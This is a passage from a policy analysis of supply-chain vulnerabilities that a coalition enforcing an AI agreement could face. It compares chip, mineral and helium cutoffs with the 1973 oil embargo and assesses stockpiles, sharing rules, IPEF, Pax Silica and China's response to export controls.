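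The importer might still make progress on its old chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, after six months the same chips could do training that would have needed 1.7 times as many chips at the start. Competitors would benefit from better methods too, so this would not close the gap.

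An embargo on only the newest chips would do less harm. If the importer could still buy older chips and multiply their number by 1.6 each year, it would miss out only on the improvement in each chip. Its relative performance would be 79% after six months and 63% after a year.

The agreement that the holder had broken could also limit the damage if, like the MIRI draft, it banned research into better AI chips. If other countries could only add more chips of the same kind, an importer with no new supplies would again be at 79% after six months. These percentages all assume that the growth measured up to 2025 continues, and that the importer owns its chips and can switch them on without anyone's permission.

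An importer could lose its computing power in a day if it rented that power abroad or if its chips had a foreign-controlled kill switch. It would then be worse off than an oil importer in 1973, which still had tankers on the way and oil in storage.

### Why a targeted embargo could hurt more than in 1973

The oil companies kept Rotterdam supplied by sending it Iranian and other non-Arab oil. A chip factory cut off by ASML could not turn to another supplier, because no other company makes the most advanced lithography machines. ASML would also know if another customer passed one on, because it installs and services the machines.

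Suppose one country normally buys 10% of a manufacturer's machines. If the manufacturer refuses to supply that country but makes as many machines as before, its other customers can have 11% more, and the embargoed country bears the entire loss. In 1973, by contrast, the production cuts hurt friendly importers too. A holder of a specialised product could hurt its target without cutting total output, and it could spare every government that stayed out of the dispute.

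Such an embargo may also cost the seller little if other buyers are already waiting for machines or chips, because the seller can serve them sooner. The seller loses the sales when demand is weak. The Arab producers were better placed, because the price rise more than made up for the oil they withheld.

AI chips are easier to reroute than the machines that make them. H100 chips are interchangeable, and at about $31,000 each in 2025 they were worth smuggling. A company in a third country can also buy chips legally and rent them to an embargoed customer, a practice the American rules of November 2026 are meant to prevent. These routes could help a laboratory that needs a few hundred chips. The largest AI supercomputers use more than 100,000 chips, which would cost over $3 billion at that price and be hard to obtain or run unnoticed.

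## Which of the oil importers' defences would work for AI supplies

After 1973 the oil importers built up stocks, agreed to share oil, used it more efficiently and found new suppliers. Importers of AI supplies could do the same, but a method that suits gallium may be useless for AI chips. The recent agreements between governments are also much weaker than the oil agreement of 1974.

### Stocks of minerals, gases and spare parts

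Refined minerals are the easiest AI supply to stockpile, because factories use small amounts and most metals keep for years. The IEA has estimated the running cost if all its members stockpiled six months' worth of imports from the largest supplier.

| Material | Running cost of a six-month stock |
|---|---|
| Gallium | About $0.8 million |
| Rare-earth magnets | Almost $90 million |
| Lithium hydroxide, for batteries | Just under $300 million |

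These figures include interest, storage and the discount on selling older material, but not the purchase price, which governments get back when they sell. By comparison, interest on the 250 million barrels needed to fill the American oil reserve would be about $1 billion a year.

Some materials need careful storage. Gallium melts at about 30°C, and lithium hydroxide lasts only about six months because it reacts with damp air. Companies order magnets to their own specifications, so the IEA thinks companies are often better placed than governments to store them. Governments can borrow more cheaply, which suits them to holding small, valuable stocks of materials such as gallium and germanium.

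Filling the stock is harder, because a government has to buy from the country it fears will cut it off. China licenses exports of many of these minerals, so it can see who is buying more than usual and refuse them. In 2025 its officials reportedly warned foreign companies not to hoard rare earths. China has suspended some of its controls until January 2027, so importers may have little time left to buy freely unless it extends the suspension again.

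Stockpiles also run out. *Critical stocks, critical stakes* (Miller and Martínez, 2025), a London School of Economics report, concludes that they help against sudden disruptions but do little about a lasting shortage. For some minerals, supply hardly responds to a change in the market even after five years.

Governments are building reserves anyway. In 2020 Japan told its resources agency to expand its rare-metal stocks to as much as 180 days of national consumption. *It took the U.S. decades to respond to the 1970s energy shock* (Bove, 2026) describes Project Vault, an American plan to store minerals for carmakers and technology companies, using a $10 billion loan from a government bank and $1.67 billion of private money. Google, General Motors and Boeing had signed up. Australia had announced a reserve of about $800 million the month before.

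A bill in Congress would create a $2.5 billion Strategic Resilience Reserve of critical minerals. According to Axios' *Bipartisan plan aims to create U.S. reserve for critical minerals*, a seven-member board like the Federal Reserve's would run it. Such a board might resist political pressure to sell, although Congress could still order sales to raise money, as it has with oil.

Gases are harder to store than metals. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for flushing out chemicals, and they have no substitute for it. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut off helium and liquefied natural gas from Qatar, and Taiwan's chipmakers began to run short by the third week of the war. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas* reports that the island had no helium reserve and only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, which fuels more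 than 40% of its power plants. The industry association asked the government to stockpile both.

Liquid helium boils away within weeks even in good containers, so a large reserve would have to hold it as a gas, under pressure or underground. This may still be worth the expense, because Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A helium reserve there would protect chip buyers everywhere, so they have a reason to help pay for it.

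Chip factories can also store spare parts for their machines. The parts keep well and the factory will use them eventually, so the main cost is interest. But parts alone will not keep a factory running for long if the machine maker withdraws its engineers or disables the machines remotely. The maker also decides how many parts to sell, and would notice a customer stockpiling them in preparation for a dispute.

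### Reserves of chips

The main obstacle to stockpiling ordinary chips is their variety. American companies use far too many kinds for the government to store them as it stores oil, according to the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, from a 2023 study of the chip industry. The study's editors wanted more research on a limited reserve. They also proposed a 25% tax credit for manufacturers on chip stocks above 45 days' supply, which would let each company stock the chips it needs.

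In *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group*, Newkirk (2025) suggests making the chips more alike. A circuit board built for a controller with 8 pins cannot take one with 12, although the number of pins usually makes no difference to how well the product works. He wants large buyers to agree on standard designs, and the government to commit to at least five years of buying these chips for a strategic reserve. The standards would help only with products that companies have yet to design, and Newkirk admits that different industries may need few chips in common.

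AI chips come in fewer types, but they become outdated quickly. If chips keep improving at the rate measured up to 2025, each year's new chips will perform 1.6 times as well as the previous year's. A chip stored for two years would then have 39% of the performance of a new one (1 ÷ 1.6²). A government that spent $310 million on 10,000 Nvidia H100s would, after two years, have the equivalent of 3,900 new chips.

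A shortage can outweigh this loss of value. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites data showing that an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier. Even so, the owner of a stored chip would have earned more by using it during those years.

A government could pay data centres for the right to take over some of their capacity in an emergency, much as electricity companies pay factories to switch off when power is short. This would avoid leaving reserve chips idle, and the owners would renew the reserve whenever they bought new chips. It would add no computing power, but it could keep hospitals, banks and defence systems running by displacing less urgent work.

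### What IPEF and Pax Silica oblige members to do

The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) is a group of 14 countries that President Biden launched in 2022. It includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, but not China or Taiwan. That September, its members were considering a formal system for sharing stocks of chips, rare earths and medical supplies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US-led Indo-Pacific nations to consider emergency chip stockpile*. Some countries were reportedly reluctant to join a scheme that sidelined China.

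The final agreement, published by DFAT as *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience*, contains no such system. A member that faces a shortage can call an emergency meeting, which should take place within 15 days. The others promise support "to the extent possible", within their own laws and with respect for market principles. They might share advice, introduce buyers to suppliers or discourage hoarding. Under the 1974 oil agreement, by contrast, members had to start delivering oil within 23 days.

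IPEF members have no duty to hold stocks or share them. Any member may take measures it considers necessary for its own security, which could include banning exports to the others. If a member breaks its promises, the others can only ask for consultations. The agreement also bars its planning teams from dealing with economic sanctions, so they could not prepare for retaliation in a dispute over AI enforcement.

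The emergency meetings could still help. Poor information worsened the panic of 1973, and officials who know how much their neighbours have in stock can give companies better reasons not to hoard.

Pax Silica is a partnership on AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. It had seven signatories then and 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In the founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, but they promise no quantities and set no rules for a shortage. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the partnership as a non-binding declaration that introduces no new chip policies.

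In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers Pax Silica the best available forum for this work but found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. He mentions a training programme with Stanford University and a pilot project to track goods through Panama. On 15 November ten participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security and resilience. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* adds that the signatories want to share information about where they depend too heavily on one supplier. The working groups could eventually draft a rule for sharing supplies.

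Some important suppliers have been reluctant to join. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reported that the Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the founding summit but declined to sign despite repeated American approaches. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June 2026. The Atlantic Council also warned that Pax Silica's members still depended on outsiders for minerals. Pax Silica would offer little protection if the United States broke an AI agreement, because the United States leads the group and controls several chokepoints.

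### A mineral-sharing rule on the 1974 model

A binding rule for minerals could copy the main features of the oil agreement: minimum stocks, required cuts in consumption and automatic sharing.

Suppose three countries each buy 90% of a refined rare earth from one holder, and each stocks six months' worth of those purchases.

| Tonnes | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly use | 50 | 30 | 20 |
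| Monthly purchases from the holder | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Stock | 270 | 162 | 108 |

The holder now embargoes C alone. C loses 18 tonnes a month. It saves 2 tonnes by cutting its use by 10% and needs the other 16 from stocks. Its own stock would last just under seven months. With access to all three stocks, it could continue for almost 34 months.

If the holder embargoes all three countries, they lose 90 tonnes a month and save 10, so they must draw 80 from their stocks. Their combined stocks last just under seven months, the same as C's stock would last C without sharing. Sharing does not help when every member loses the same proportion of its supply. The oil importers were better protected against a cutoff of every member because some of them, above all the United States, produced much of their own oil.

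The rule could also fail when only C is under embargo. The holder could sell to A and B on condition that they pass nothing on, as the Arab ministers did with some friendly countries in December 1973. A and B could still give C material they had bought earlier, but the holder might then cut them off too. Some of the material might also be in a form C cannot use, such as magnets that are the wrong shape for its motors, or rare-earth oxide if C has no factory to turn it into metal.

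### A sharing rule for computing power

Computing power is easier to deliver than oil because nobody has to move the chips. If a holder stopped selling chips to C, companies in C could rent time on machines in A and B, perhaps within days.

Deciding how much C has lost is harder. The oil agreement compared supplies with past consumption, and by that measure C has lost nothing, because its old chips still work. The rule would have to compare C's computing power with what it would have had without the cutoff, and governments could keep disputing that estimate.

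Suppose the members agree that everyone's computing power would have grown 2.5 times a year, as the largest systems did up to 2025. C had a fifth of the group's total, and now it receives no new chips. If the members share equally, each ends up with this fraction of what it expected:

shared performance = 1 − *s*(1 − *r*)

Here *s* is C's normal share of the group's computing power, and *r* is C's performance without help, as a fraction of what it expected. *s* is 20% and, after a year, *r* is 40%, so each member of the group has 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 88% of the performance it expected.

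| Length of cutoff | C without help | Every member, with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 93% |
| 1 year | 40% | 88% |
| 2 years | 16% | 83% |

Sharing would help C greatly and harm the others moderately. But A and B would have to give up 7% of their computing power after six months and 17% after two years, and they have none to spare. AI companies were already limiting their customers' use in 2026 because they could not get enough chips, according to CNAS. Governments also regard computing power as a source of military and commercial advantage, so they might resist lending it even to allies.

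The holder could also block sharing. It could sell chips to A and B only if they agreed not to rent them to C. If the United States were the holder, it could also order Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run most of the world's rented computing, to refuse C's business.

### How far better algorithms can replace chips

At the rate of improvement cited earlier, better methods let AI developers train an equally good model with a third as much computing power each year. Together with 2.5 times as much computing power, this would normally multiply what a developer can do by 7.5 a year. A developer that gets no new chips has only the better methods, which multiply it by 3. Its speed compared with normal is:

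relative speed = ln(3) ÷ ln(7.5) = 0.55

In a year without new chips, the developer would make about six and a half months of normal progress, leaving it about five and a half months behind where it would have been. That delay is much less alarming than the loss of 60% of its expected computing power. After two years, the developer would be 11 months behind.

This assumes that research on better methods continues at full speed, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If better methods multiplied what the developer could do by only 1.7 a year, the developer would make just over three months' progress. A developer in an embargoed country can copy published methods, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

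Better methods have also not reduced the demand for chips in normal times. CNAS found that growth in the use of AI had outweighed the savings. When American cars became more efficient, extra driving cancelled only 10–20% of the fuel saved, but cheaper AI seems to have encouraged so much extra use that total demand rose. This matters less in a cutoff, because companies are limited to the chips they own, and every improvement lets them do more with those chips.

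### How long new factories and refineries take

Building a factory for advanced chips takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took more than four years. The company now plans to spend $165 billion on building there, including five more factories, but customers had booked the fourth factory's entire output before construction on it began.

The chip industry has little spare capacity. TSMC has run its most heavily used production lines at or above their planned limits since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. Chipmakers are wary of building more than they can sell. Repeated gluts reduced the number of large memory-chip makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three, and those three cut investment in 2023 and 2024 when they were losing money. If governments want idle factories for an emergency, like the idle Texan wells of the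 1950s, they will have to pay for them.

Mineral refineries are also slow to build, even at an existing mine. The American company MP Materials restarted the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California around the start of 2018 and at first sent its output to China for processing. It began separating rare earths itself in 2023. The US government has since become its largest shareholder and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which should protect it if China floods the market.

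Japan has been trying to depend less on Chinese rare earths since 2010, when China restricted exports to it during a dispute over a fishing boat. The Japanese government helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and manufacturers found ways to use less of the scarcest rare earths. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% in roughly a decade, but Japan was still exposed when China imposed new controls in 2025.

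### How China adjusted to American chip controls

China's experience is the closest test of these defences so far. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It later tightened the rules several times, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted their exports of chipmaking equipment.

Chinese companies stocked up before each new restriction. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on chipmaking machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and about 40% in 2024. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, used another company to order from TSMC. Researchers at CSIS estimated that it got more than 2 million processors this way, enough for about a million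 of its best AI chips.

China also made more chips at home. By 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, could produce fairly advanced processors without extreme ultraviolet machines, though at higher cost and with more defects. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while some industry analysts expected about 800,000. Part of the higher figure came from the processors that TSMC had made, so it includes stockpiling as well as domestic production.

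Chinese developers also learned to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million for a model of roughly similar ability released five months earlier. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips it could buy legally before the rules changed, and its figure leaves out earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

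CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, although the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the 2025 price of an H100, 140,000 chips would have cost more than $4 billion. In 2026 President Trump ordered three crackdowns on illegal transfers of Nvidia chips to China, according to Business Today.

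Together these measures kept Chinese AI companies competitive but did not end the shortage. In May 2026, three and a half years after the first controls, CNAS still described China as severely short of chips.

Most importers would find it harder to adjust than China has. The United States tightened its export rules in stages, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up, and for long periods it let Nvidia sell them weaker chips. China also has a huge home market, a large chip industry and a government willing to subsidise it for years. A small country that suddenly lost all its supplies would have none of these advantages. But China faced several supplier countries acting together, while a coalition in an AI enforcement dispute might face only one.

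The controls cost the seller less than it might seem. When uncertainty over government approval stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia used the factory capacity to make newer chips for American customers, according to CNAS.

### If the dispute is over within months

If an AI enforcement dispute ends within a few months, new factories will come too late, and only stocks and sharing will help. Similar past disputes give this argument some support.

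| Cutoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Arab embargo on the United States, 1973–74 | Five months |
| China's restrictions on rare earths for Japan, 2010 | About two months |
| China's wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Suspended after about a month |
| Closure of the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | More than nine months, with interruptions |
| American chip controls on China, from 2022 | More than four years so far |

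The short disputes ended when one side accepted a compromise. A state that broke an AI agreement because it thought advanced AI was vital to its security might be less willing to compromise, and so might its opponents. Sanctions on North Korea have lasted two decades.

The argument also considers only what importers do after the cutoff begins. In 2026 the pipelines around the Strait of Hormuz supplied more oil than the IEA's emergency release, because Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had built them years earlier. A refinery or chip factory that is already running when a dispute starts helps from the first day, and it makes the stocks last longer:

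duration = months of normal use in stock ÷ (1 − share from other suppliers − share saved)

| Share from other suppliers | Share saved | How long a six-month stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8.6 months |
| 50% | 10% | 15 months |

A country that can get half its minerals from other suppliers and cut its use of them by a tenth would outlast any of the shorter disputes. Governments therefore need to start building these defences before a dispute, when the expense is hardest to justify to voters.

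Efficiency gains can help within months if they require only new software or different priorities. A developer can adopt a better training method without building anything, whereas redesigning a motor to use fewer rare earths takes years.

### If the coalition has already limited its own computing

A coalition that enforces limits on AI may need fewer AI chips. If its members agreed to freeze their total computing power, they would need new chips only to replace those that fail. If a tenth fail each year, a member that received no chips for a year would still have 90% of the computing power it was allowed. Without the freeze, it would have only 36% of the computing power it had expected.

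The advantage depends on what the agreement limits. MIRI's draft treaty bans very large training runs and puts large groups of chips under monitoring, but companies would still want more chips to run existing models for more customers. Withholding chips would hurt them, although it would not stop them from doing anything the treaty forbids.

A freeze also leaves the coalition exposed because a state that has broken the agreement can keep adding chips while the others do not. If the coalition decided it had to catch up, it would suddenly need the chips that the violator was withholding. Losing access to chips alone might therefore do the coalition little economic harm but still matter for its security.

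The holder could also withhold ordinary chips, which cars, telephone networks and medical equipment all need. The AI agreement would not reduce the demand for those. In 2021 a shortage of chips worth a few dollars each left cars unfinished outside factories and cost the motor industry an estimated $210 billion, according to CNAS. Newkirk warns that a few companies, concentrated in China, make many of the simplest chips.

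China used such chips in a dispute with the Netherlands in 2025. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap chips for cars. Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged most of its chips. By the end of October, Honda had to cut car production in North America. China began to grant exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. It had given way to the loss of cheap parts within two months, though the Dutch minister called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

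A limit on AI computing would have made no difference in that case. A coalition that wants to enforce such a limit would need stocks of minerals and ordinary chips more than stocks of AI chips.

### Splitting the coalition with exemptions

A holder does not have to defeat the whole coalition if it can persuade some members to drop the sanctions. It could announce that it would restore normal supplies to any country that did so.

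Suppose ten members each impose sanctions that cost the holder $1 billion a month, and the holder's cutoff costs each member $3 billion a month. A member that leaves saves $3 billion a month, while the holder still faces nine-tenths of the sanctions. Each member might reasonably think that its own departure would make little difference, but if all ten leave for that reason, the sanctions end.

The Arab producers' exemptions in 1973 left less oil for neutral countries. A supplier of specialised goods, by contrast, could cut off one country in a group of ten importers, supply the other nine in full, and lose only its sales to the tenth.

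If China were under sanctions, it could begin by exempting the Netherlands and South Korea from its own export restrictions, so that they would have more to lose if they withheld lithography machines and memory chips. It could also exempt single companies, because it already decides many export licences case by case. A carmaker that expected a licence would have a strong reason to lobby its own government for a softer policy. Business groups had little influence in 1973, but the oil producers had no way to reward individual companies for lobbying.

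Exemptions would weaken the coalition's sharing rule too. The exempted countries would be the ones with supplies to spare, and the holder could forbid them to pass any on. To prepare, members could agree in advance that an exempted country must keep up its sanctions and release material from the stocks it already owns. They could also promise money to countries under embargo. An exempted member could pay without breaking the holder's conditions on resale, but the money would not replace the magnets that factories need.

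None of this would stop a frightened government from leaving. In 1973 Britain refused to share oil with the Netherlands, although both belonged to the European Community. A duty to help would make such a refusal more embarrassing. Large national stocks might help more, because a government with six months' supply has less reason to accept the first exemption it is offered.
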